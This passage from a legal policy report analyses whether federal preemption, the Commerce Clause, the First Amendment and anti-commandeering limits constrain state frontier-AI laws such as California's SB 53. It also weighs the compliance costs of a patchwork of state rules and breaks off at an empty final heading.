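EPIC similarly argues in its comments that the administration is trying to get around Congress. It also argues that obeying a state law could not deceive anyone, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law and not to discriminate against them. The FTC itself has used section 5 against biased technology. In 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to prevent harm from facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers. EPIC notes the FTC's finding that the harm fell especially on women and on Black, Asian and Latino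 customers.

EPIC is persuasive on preemption but goes too far when it says the FTC treats compliance itself as deceptive. The proposal concerns changes that companies hide from users. A person who asks for the most accurate prediction might well feel misled by a hidden adjustment, even one that state law required. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) makes a version of this point, treating the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue.

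Even without legal force, the statement could affect how companies behave. A developer might cut back its bias testing to avoid an FTC investigation, then face a lawsuit from a state for doing too little. The digital rights group EFF (2026) fears that the vague wording would let officials pressure companies over their models' output. Courts may never review that pressure if companies give in before the FTC sues.

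### The administration's best argument

The administration can argue that the Constitution and existing federal statutes already limit what states may do, and that the executive branch's job is to enforce those limits. It can make this argument without claiming that an executive order can override state law. In *Arizona v. United States*, the executive branch sued and won most of the case without a new law from Congress.

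Agencies can also preempt state law on questions Congress has not specifically addressed. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal safety regulation blocked a lawsuit against a carmaker for not installing an airbag. The regulation was designed to give carmakers a choice of safety devices, and the lawsuit would have taken that choice away. By the same logic, AI is subject to federal law even though Congress has yet to pass an AI statute.

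If Congress takes years to act, the strictest states may in practice set national policy, because one state's demands can change a model for customers everywhere, including people who cannot vote in that state. The administration can say that it is using the tools it has in the meantime, and that its main target is laws that distort what models tell people. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, distinguishes child safety and transparency rules from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

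This is a good argument for suing over a particular conflict but a poor one for a general federal policy against state AI laws, because *Geier* involved a binding regulation from an agency that Congress had told to set car safety standards. Congress has not told any agency to set standards for frontier models, and it has repeatedly declined to block state AI laws. A failed bill does not prove that Congress wanted the states to regulate, but it also gives the president no extra authority.

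Under the institute's distinction, the administration also has fewer arguments against the frontier laws. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and it does not require developers to change a model's truthful answers. To challenge it without a new statute, the Justice Department would probably have to argue that it compels speech or burdens interstate commerce.

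## What does the Constitution forbid states and Congress to do?

A court can strike down a state AI law even if it conflicts with no federal statute, because the Constitution also limits the states. States may not unduly burden interstate commerce, make companies speak without a good enough reason, or run their own foreign policy. Congress may override state laws, but the Constitution forbids it to give orders to state legislatures.

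Lawyers are still mostly predicting how these limits will apply to AI. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any of the three frontier laws is constitutional. The closest ruling is on a different California law, which covers training data.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Rulings on AI regulation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant Commerce Clause | States | None known; xAI raised it against Colorado, but that case is on hold |
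| First Amendment | States and Congress | A judge refused to block California's training-data law; xAI's appeal is pending |
| Foreign affairs powers | States | None known |
| Anti-commandeering rule | Congress | None, because Congress has not passed a ban on state AI laws |

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this grant of power also restrains the states when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, quotes the Court calling it a "further, negative command".

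A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses almost always fails. A law that treats everyone alike faces an easier test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of at its plant in California. The grower would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant, mainly so the boxes would name Arizona as the source. The Court struck down the order, but said judges should uphold an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

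Challengers rarely win under *Pike*. *Dormant Commerce Clause*, an article on state antitrust laws, finds that challengers have done best against rules on transportation and national sports leagues, where the burden of differing state rules is easiest to see. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), for example, Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so no truck could legally drive through both states without changing its equipment.

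Opponents of state AI laws would prefer a simpler rule, that no state may control what companies do elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected a version of that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small stalls, even if the farm was in Iowa. The producers proposed what the Court called an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state, and none of the nine justices accepted it. The Court explained that the older cases the producers relied on involved states that had favored their own businesses.

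The justices split on how to apply *Pike*. Three, including Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four, again including Gorsuch, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. Six justices still accepted *Pike* balancing, so challengers can keep using it. *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), calls the decision splintered and the law confused. But *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), from the International Center for Law & Economics, which argues that courts should police such laws, concedes that *Ross* signals a retreat.

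### SB 53 under the commerce test

California's SB 53 does not discriminate against out-of-state companies on its face. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds wherever a company is based. A challenger would need evidence that legislators secretly meant to protect local firms, which is hard to imagine because much of the law's burden falls on Californian companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

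The next question is whether the law regulates conduct outside the state. Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in California. After *Ross*, the developer cannot win a challenge to a California law merely because it trained the model in Texas.

Unlike the pork law, which restricted sales in California, SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, and its definition of a developer does not mention California sales. A large developer must also report on risks from internal use, which might happen entirely in Texas. A company with no customers, staff or computers in California would have a strong objection, because *Ross* did not approve state control over businesses with no connection to the state. But the leading developers all do business in California, so this argument would help few of them.

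The remaining test is *Pike*, which requires the challenger to show that the law's burden is clearly excessive. Suppose five large developers each spend $5 million a year to comply, or $25 million in total. Counting only property damage, the law would be worth that cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe in California by 2.5 percentage points. If the total were $300 million, the cut would have to be 30 points. Nobody can measure the law's effect on such a risk, and that uncertainty favors the state because the challenger must prove its case.

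The best argument against the state is that a company can't easily build a different model for each state. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that state rules on model development could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and become national standards in practice. It advises states to regulate harmful uses within their borders instead. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can tell where its users are and follow local law. A chatbot company can add a warning for users in California, but training a separate frontier model for them would be far more expensive.

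This argument would be strong if California required a training method that Texas prohibited, a conflict like the one over mudguards. It is much weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires documents. A developer can write one framework that satisfies California, New York and Illinois, and sell the same model in all three. SB 53 would therefore probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge. A law that dictated how to train models would be at greater risk, though *Ross* would help the state defend that law too.

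Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* noted that nobody had yet asked a court to apply the doctrine to the state AI laws it discussed. PPC Land reported that xAI's April 2026 complaint against Colorado included such a claim, but Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled on it.

### When a safety disclosure is compelled speech

The First Amendment is a greater threat to the frontier laws, because they work mainly by making companies publish information, which the Supreme Court treats as compelled speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply, and whether a law survives often depends on which one the court chooses.

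Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that tells a speaker what to say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict commercial speech, such as advertising. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), such a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

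The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court said Ohio could require him to disclose that they might owe those costs. A state may compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

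*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder for states to use. California required some clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because it covers only uncontroversial information and abortion is controversial. Companies have since argued that many other required disclosures are controversial.

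The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has accepted some of those arguments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that California could make companies disclose their existing policies, but not their views on politically contentious categories chosen by the state. In another 2024 case, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the court thought the law made businesses give opinions about what was harmful.

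The same court has been more lenient toward laws that require companies to state plain facts about products. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that required retailers to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But courts have blocked mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientific disagreement can therefore count as controversy even when the subject is not political.

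### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

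xAI argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague to follow. It claimed that California was trying to influence what xAI's models say by targeting data the state considered biased. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company describing the law as "content- and viewpoint-based", which would call for strict scrutiny.

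Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose among models. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. He found nothing in the law's text intended to change models' output, and noted that the remark about biased data came from a labor group that supported the bill.

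Bernal rejected the vagueness claim for now because the law lists what a summary must include. He also found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

The ruling was a limited victory for California. Bernal chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. He said xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" after both sides gather evidence, but not the likelihood of success required for a preliminary injunction. California may still have to prove that the summaries are useful to consumers and that a narrower law could not achieve as much.

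xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its brief for the state's side, which argues that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work. A lawyer for another group supporting California told Transformer that the state would probably win, but that a broad loss could endanger almost any disclosure law.

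On November 18, xAI asked the appeals court to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so the law remains in force. The court could rule narrowly, since it only has to decide whether Bernal was right to refuse a preliminary injunction.

### Which parts of SB 53 are at risk

A Ninth Circuit decision on climate disclosures may be a better guide to SB 53's prospects than the training-data case. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, issued on November 9, 2026. The court let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, but held that the state probably could not make them report emissions from their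 suppliers and customers or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

At the January hearing, the judges asked about the difference between standardized facts and narratives that depend on a company's judgment (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, 2026). The outcome broadly follows that distinction. A company can calculate emissions from its own fuel use fairly directly, but it needs many more assumptions to estimate its customers' emissions or the effect of climate change on its profits.

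By this standard, the basic contents of SB 53's transparency reports look constitutional, because a model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product that help customers choose.

The framework is harder to classify. *X Corp.* suggests that a state may require a company to publish its existing policies, and the leading developers had safety policies before SB 53. But the law also requires a company without a policy to write one, and to cover topics the state chose. California can reply that each company sets its own thresholds and doesn't have to agree with the state about how dangerous AI is.

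The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are the part of SB 53 most open to legal challenge. They resemble the climate-risk reports and the children's risk assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked, because the company has to judge how likely a harm is. Experts also disagree widely about catastrophic risk from AI, so a challenger could cite the glyphosate cases. The state's best answer is that the glyphosate warnings made companies repeat a claim they disputed, while a developer can truthfully report under SB 53 that it found little risk.

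California would also have to show that the summaries are commercial speech. This was fairly easy for training data, which affects how well a model works for its buyer. It is harder for a safety framework, which mainly protects people who may never use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The state could argue that customers also care whether a product is likely to cause a disaster, and that a business buying access to a model wants to know whether its supplier is careful.

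SB 53 could survive even strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. The dispute would be about whether a narrower law would work as well. A company might argue that it could send its risk assessments to the state in confidence, as it already does with those covering internal use. California could reply that publication lets outside researchers check claims that the state often cannot. Confidential reporting would still raise the constitutional question, because the assessments of risks to children were not public either.

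If a court struck down only the risk summaries, much of the law could remain, including its whistleblower protections, which do not require companies to publish anything. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. Congress cannot solve the problem by moving the same disclosures into a federal law, because the First Amendment also applies to Congress. Companies could challenge the FRONTIER Act's transparency reports on the same grounds.

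### Foreign affairs and military uses

The Constitution gives the federal government control over treaties, war and foreign relations. The Trump administration could argue that this leaves states no authority over AI models with military uses, even without a federal statute. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* notes that the White House's March 2026 framework calls AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy implications.

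*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) offers limited support. A Massachusetts law largely barred the state from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress then imposed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them as diplomacy required. The Supreme Court struck down the state law because it interfered with that flexibility. The decision depended on a federal statute, so it does not show what happens when Congress has not legislated.

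*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer, and it also involved a California disclosure law. The state required insurers to reveal policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. Meanwhile, the president agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary process. The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with the president's policy, even though Congress had not passed a statute overriding the state law.

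The federal policy in *Garamendi* rested on agreements with foreign governments, and the Court later stressed in *Medellín v. Texas* that this line of cases is narrow. Trump's executive order on state AI laws is not an agreement with a foreign government. An essay in the Harvard Law Review observes that the order presents state AI laws as a threat to national security without identifying existing statutes that clearly override them. The administration made a similar argument in 2019 against California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets, and a federal judge rejected it the next year.

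The argument would be much stronger if the president made an agreement that SB 53 obstructed. Suppose the United States and China agreed to exchange information about dangerous models and keep it secret. If SB 53 required a developer to publish the same information, a court could follow *Garamendi* and block that requirement. Even then, the developer might avoid the conflict by using SB 53's exception for information that would endanger national security if published.

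The administration could also cite *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), in which the Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law without relying on any statute or agreement. Oregon's courts had used the law to judge communist governments before letting people in those countries inherit. The Supreme Court has rarely relied on *Zschernig* since, but the Ninth Circuit used its reasoning in 2012 against a California law on insurance claims from the Armenian genocide. In both cases the states were judging foreign events. SB 53 deals with public safety, a traditional state responsibility, and applies the same rules whatever country a company or its customers come from.

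States may have less power over models built for the armed forces. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Court limited state lawsuits over the design of military equipment when the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, even though no statute required that limit. If the Pentagon ordered a model without certain safeguards, a state probably could not punish the developer for leaving them out. This precedent threatens state design rules more than it threatens SB 53, which requires developers to publish a framework but does not prescribe specific safeguards. The precedent would also protect only the military model, not the version that the company sells to everyone else.

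### Can Congress simply forbid states to regulate AI?

Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and hardly anyone doubts that it could regulate frontier developers. But under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress cannot command state governments. The Supreme Court inferred this rule from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers not given to the federal government to the states or the people.

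The leading case is *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which New Jersey wanted to legalize sports betting. A federal law barred states from authorizing it, though the provision at issue did not ban betting itself. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey because Congress had given the state's legislature an order. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* stresses that *Murphy* treats an order not to pass a law as just as intrusive as an order to pass one.

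Under *Murphy*, a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on one of Congress's powers and regulates private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. The House's 2025 moratorium easily meets the first requirement because AI companies sell across state lines. Scholars disagree about whether it regulates private parties.

Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that the moratorium on state AI laws was not valid preemption, because it told states what they could not enforce and put no duties on AI companies. The article contrasts it with the Airline Deregulation Act, which also bars states from enforcing certain laws. The Court cited that act in *Murphy* as valid preemption because it gives airlines a right to operate under federal rules alone. No comparable federal rules exist for AI. If any ban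 on state laws counted as a right for the businesses it helped, the article says, Congress could evade the anti-commandeering rule whenever it liked.

Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, disagrees, though he thinks a ban without federal rules would be bad policy. He points out that under *Murphy*, courts must look past a provision's wording to its effect on private parties. A right does not need a regulatory program around it. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for instance, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a scheme to regulate them. Riggs reads a moratorium as giving people a right to be free from a certain kind of state law, and notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a robust federal scheme.

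Riggs has the better argument for most of what the moratorium would have covered. The sports-betting provision gave nobody any new freedom, because people in New Jersey remained subject to the state's ban on betting. The moratorium, however, would have given developers a defense if California sued them for violating SB 53. That looks like a private right, and recognizing it would not make every federal order to a state constitutional, since the sports-betting provision would still be unconstitutional.

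His argument works less well for state rules about the government's own use of AI. If the moratorium reached a state's ban on police use of facial recognition, it would stop the state from controlling its own officers but would not protect any private company from regulation. A court could see this as a direct order to the state. Congress can sometimes regulate states and private parties together, and in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) the Court upheld a law that did so for the sale of drivers' personal data. But the moratorium set no such common rule for using AI.

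Supporters of a moratorium also cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which has barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 without imposing a federal tax instead. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* replies that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate that kind of ban too. The tax law also covers much less than a ban on nearly all state AI laws, so its survival does not show that a moratorium would be constitutional.

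Congress could reduce the risk by changing the wording. Riggs suggests declaring everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date. This would make the private right explicit, though opponents could still argue that Congress must regulate AI before it can displace the states.

A bill that imposes federal duties largely avoids the dispute. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors. Its ban on state rules covering those subjects would give developers a right to follow the federal rules alone, much like the airlines' right in *Murphy*. The Constitution does not require Congress to match every state duty it removes, or to make federal rules as strict as the state rules they replace.

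Even if Congress regulates AI companies directly, it cannot order states to help enforce its rules. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers, even though Congress also regulated gun sellers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by letting state attorneys general choose whether to take part in enforcement. If Congress required a state's attorney general to investigate AI companies, the state could refuse.

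## Does a patchwork of state rules cost more than it is worth?

Congress could constitutionally replace most state AI rules with federal ones. The case for doing so depends partly on how much the differences between states cost. Those differences have cost frontier developers little so far, because California, New York and Illinois wrote nearly the same law. Companies that use AI to hire, lend or chat with customers face more varied rules, and most of the alarming cost estimates are about those.

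### One rule or many

A second set of rules costs companies money even when it adds almost nothing to the first, because they have to read it, file its forms and watch for changes. If the two sets conflict, a company may have to build two products or leave a state. Much of the cost of a state's rule can also fall on customers and shareholders elsewhere, so the state's legislators have less reason to consider whether the rule is worth it.

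Differing state laws also have advantages. People disagree about how much risk to accept, and separate laws let more of them live under a rule they like. States can also copy what works elsewhere. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) surveys this idea, which is called laboratory federalism. And a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one, provided its effects stay inside the state. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, doubts that they do. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment", he told *Reason*.

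*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, compares nine approaches to frontier AI and treats the states as useful places to test rules. The strictest bills failed, more modest ones became law, and none of the newer bills kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. But these results mostly show what legislators would pass. Only California's frontier law is in force, so the states have produced little evidence about which rules prevent harm.

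### Oates's decentralization theorem

Oates argued in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism* that letting each state choose its own policy is at least as good as any uniform policy, and better if the states want different things. The argument assumes that the policy affects only the people in the state that adopts it and that a central government could not provide it more cheaply. *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) stresses that the gains from letting states choose also depend on people with different preferences living in different places.

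Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 10. Residents of one state want 8 and residents of another want 4. A rule that differs from what a state's residents want costs them $1 million a year times the square of the gap, so a gap of 2 costs $4 million a year and a gap of 4 costs $16 million.

| Arrangement | Cost to strict state's residents | Cost to lenient state's residents | Developers' extra cost |
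|---|---|---|---|
| Each state sets its own rule | $0 | $0 | Cost of a second rulebook |
| Uniform rule of 6 | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Strict state's rule of 8 applies everywhere | $0 | $16 million | $0 |
| No rule | $64 million | $16 million | $0 |

The uniform rule of 6 is the better choice if a second rulebook costs more than $8 million a year. If the states wanted 7 and 5, the break-even point would fall to $2 million, but following two rulebooks that similar would also cost less. Having no rule, as under a moratorium without federal duties, costs residents $80 million, so it is justified only if developers save more than that.

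If each step of strictness in one state also gives people in the other $2 million worth of protection, and neither state counts that benefit, both will choose rules that are too lenient. A uniform rule of 6 would not fix this, because the states' combined strictness would still be 12. Congress could do better with a rule of 7. The mismatch would then cost residents $10 million, but the added step in each state would bring a total of $4 million in protection, so the break-even cost of a second rulebook would fall from $8 million to $6 million. If each step were worth $4 million to the other state, the best uniform rule would be 8, and any extra compliance cost from a second rulebook would justify it.

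Spillovers can also be harmful. If each step of strictness cost the other state $2 million, perhaps through higher prices, the break-even point would again be $6 million, but the best uniform rule would be 5. Both kinds of spillover strengthen the case for federal action, but beneficial spillovers favor a stricter federal rule and harmful ones favor a looser one.

Spillovers between states strengthen the case for a federal rule only if Congress chooses well. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that larger spillovers can favor state control when the states would provide more of the public good than the central government. In the example, stricter rules in one state might also protect people in other states. If Congress still set strictness at 5, each extra $1 million of that protection per step of strictness would add $2 million to the advantage of leaving the rules to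 the states.

Frontier AI has large effects across state lines. A pandemic that began with a model's help would spread beyond any one state, and anyone in Ohio can read a safety framework published under California law. This makes frontier safety a better candidate for federal rules than, say, the use of chatbots in a state's schools. The Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) adds that a state cannot control how people elsewhere misuse a model. The paper goes too far in claiming that states cannot compel developers beyond their borders, since a state can regulate an out-of-state company that does business within its borders.

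### Whether the three frontier laws conflict

Supporters of preemption often cite the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduce each year. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), an Institute for Family Studies memo, found that only 26 of the bills enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. Only three states have laws that bind frontier developers on catastrophic risk.

Law firms describe those three laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "a de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to build a single compliance program around the shortest deadlines. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework meant to meet all three states' requirements. But Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork",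 and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says New York has created "another unique state standard".

The laws differ, but a company can obey all of them at once. If it reports an incident within New York's 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. If it hires an auditor to comply with Illinois's law, it breaks no rule in New York or California.

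The Illinois audits are the most expensive difference among the state rules. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the trade group NetChoice, calls them "an impossible compliance burden" because frontier safety has no established standards or certified auditors. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the audits are modest and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. The shortage is real, but "impossible" is too strong for a modest check that companies have about 18 months to prepare for.

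Chatbot laws are a better example of a patchwork. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* reports researchers' complaint that states define chatbots differently and impose inconsistent requirements. Hayden notes that Texas requires age checks on websites with tools for making sexual material harmful to minors, while California's and New Hampshire's chatbot laws do not require them. A company might need different features in different states. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of these differences in place.

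### What the cost estimates measure

The few estimates of compliance costs for frontier developers are low. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a nonprofit that wanted strict rules, estimated the cost of meeting a draft European requirement for testing, outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of a €2 billion investment. It assumed five additional employees would spend a little over five months on testing, at San Francisco salaries. For a model trained with a hundredth as much computing, the share rose to 1.34 percent because the costs are largely fixed.

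Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of such laws, reached a similar order of magnitude by a very different method. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he had several language models read an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act and estimate the work needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $400 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $1.1 million, or about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million.

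A federal rule would also impose compliance costs. Under President Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on advanced models. It estimated that compliance would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculates that this is about 333 hours per company and notes that trade groups thought the estimate much too low.

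These figures are all forecasts, and the language models' answers are closer to informed guesses than measurements. None includes the cost of delaying a release, which could matter more to a leading developer than staff time. But the figures would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before paperwork became a serious expense for a company that spends billions on AI.

The much larger estimates mostly concern other kinds of rules. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce warn of up to 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost output by 2030. They took a projection that Colorado's 2024 discrimination law would cut the state's productivity by 1 percent and applied it to the whole country. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect.

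The App Association (2025) cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure is for European regulation and does not measure the cost of obeying a second or third state's version of the same rule.

The highest figure comes from a technology trade group, CCIA. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) starts with a forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It then credits preemption with all of the resulting tax revenue, $561 billion over ten years, as if AI would add nothing to the economy without preemption. If state laws prevented 5 percent of that growth, the lost revenue would be $28 billion. The other $39 billion of the $600 billion total rests mainly on a guess that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20 percent.

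Supporters of state laws also have weak numbers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025) compares the number of AI laws in each state with how often residents search for AI tools, and concludes that the laws do not reduce public interest and may increase it. But a state such as California could have many AI laws and many searches because it has a large technology industry. Search rates are also poor evidence of whether the laws discourage people from building AI tools.

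### What small firms pay

The frontier laws cost small firms very little. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is aimed at small developers. A start-up below the revenue threshold has only the basic duties and needs no safety framework or audit, and few start-ups could afford to train a frontier model anyway. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More companies will therefore face these duties eventually, but only those with very large computing budgets.

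Critics also worry about indirect costs. The investment firm a16z argued in 2025 that the legislature's version of the RAISE Act would burden small and open-source developers far from New York, who often have no general counsel. That version also covered models trained on another model's outputs. The final law's revenue test removes most of that concern. Large developers could still raise their prices to cover compliance, but customers would hardly notice if the estimates above are roughly right.

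State rules on how businesses use AI could cost enough to hurt a small company. California's privacy agency has written rules for automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and hiring. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports the agency's estimate that each start-up will pay tens of thousands of dollars. Crenshaw and Richards put the annual cost to a small Californian business at nearly $16,000, including the cost of new privacy and cybersecurity rules. The FRONTIER Act would not reduce these costs, so a federal law on catastrophic risk is unlikely to give start-ups much relief from state AI rules.

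### The California effect

A large state can set the rule for the whole country when companies need its market and would rather make one product than two. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* (2025) calls this the "California effect" and cites the state's car emission and privacy rules as earlier examples. California also has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes California and the federal government as the two governments best able to bind frontier developers.

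*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of European regulation, describes two ways rules can spread. Companies may choose to apply a rule everywhere, or other governments may copy it into their own laws. Both have happened with SB 53. Developers publish their frameworks online for everyone, and New York and Illinois borrowed much of the law's text.

Voters in the other 47 states had no say in any of this. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* objects that one legislature's preferences could decide the nation's AI policy. In the earlier example, applying the strict state's rule everywhere costs the lenient state's residents $16 million, four times as much as the compromise. The California effect also weakens the argument that state experiments limit the damage from a bad rule, because a bad California rule could affect customers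 in every state.

How serious this is depends on the rule. If California dictated how companies train their models, Texans would have to use the resulting models. SB 53 affects Texans less, because it mostly requires developers to publish documents. Leaving frontier developers unregulated would raise a similar problem of consent, since a Californian harmed by a model built in Texas had no vote there either. Only Congress represents everyone affected, which is a good reason for it to write a federal rule, but not for it to block state rules without replacing them.

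### Do state rules help China?

The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that Chinese companies benefit from a single national set of rules while American start-ups spend engineers' time on contradictory ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute similarly said in testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that a patchwork would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" as the race begins.

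This argument depends on state laws delaying the development of frontier models, and there is little evidence so far that they do. SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that CSIS says could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Federal export controls on Anthropic later interrupted a release. State rules might even help a little against China, because they require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

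The argument is more plausible for AI adoption. A hospital chain or bank that operates in 30 states might put off using a tool if it had to check 30 sets of rules first. But public distrust can also slow adoption. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* calls the concerns behind the president's order "largely a matter of false urgency" and warns that overriding state laws before federal rules exist could make Americans more wary of AI. Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* also calls for federal standards before preemption. Neither side has measured how much its preferred policy would change adoption.

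### Harmonizing without preemption

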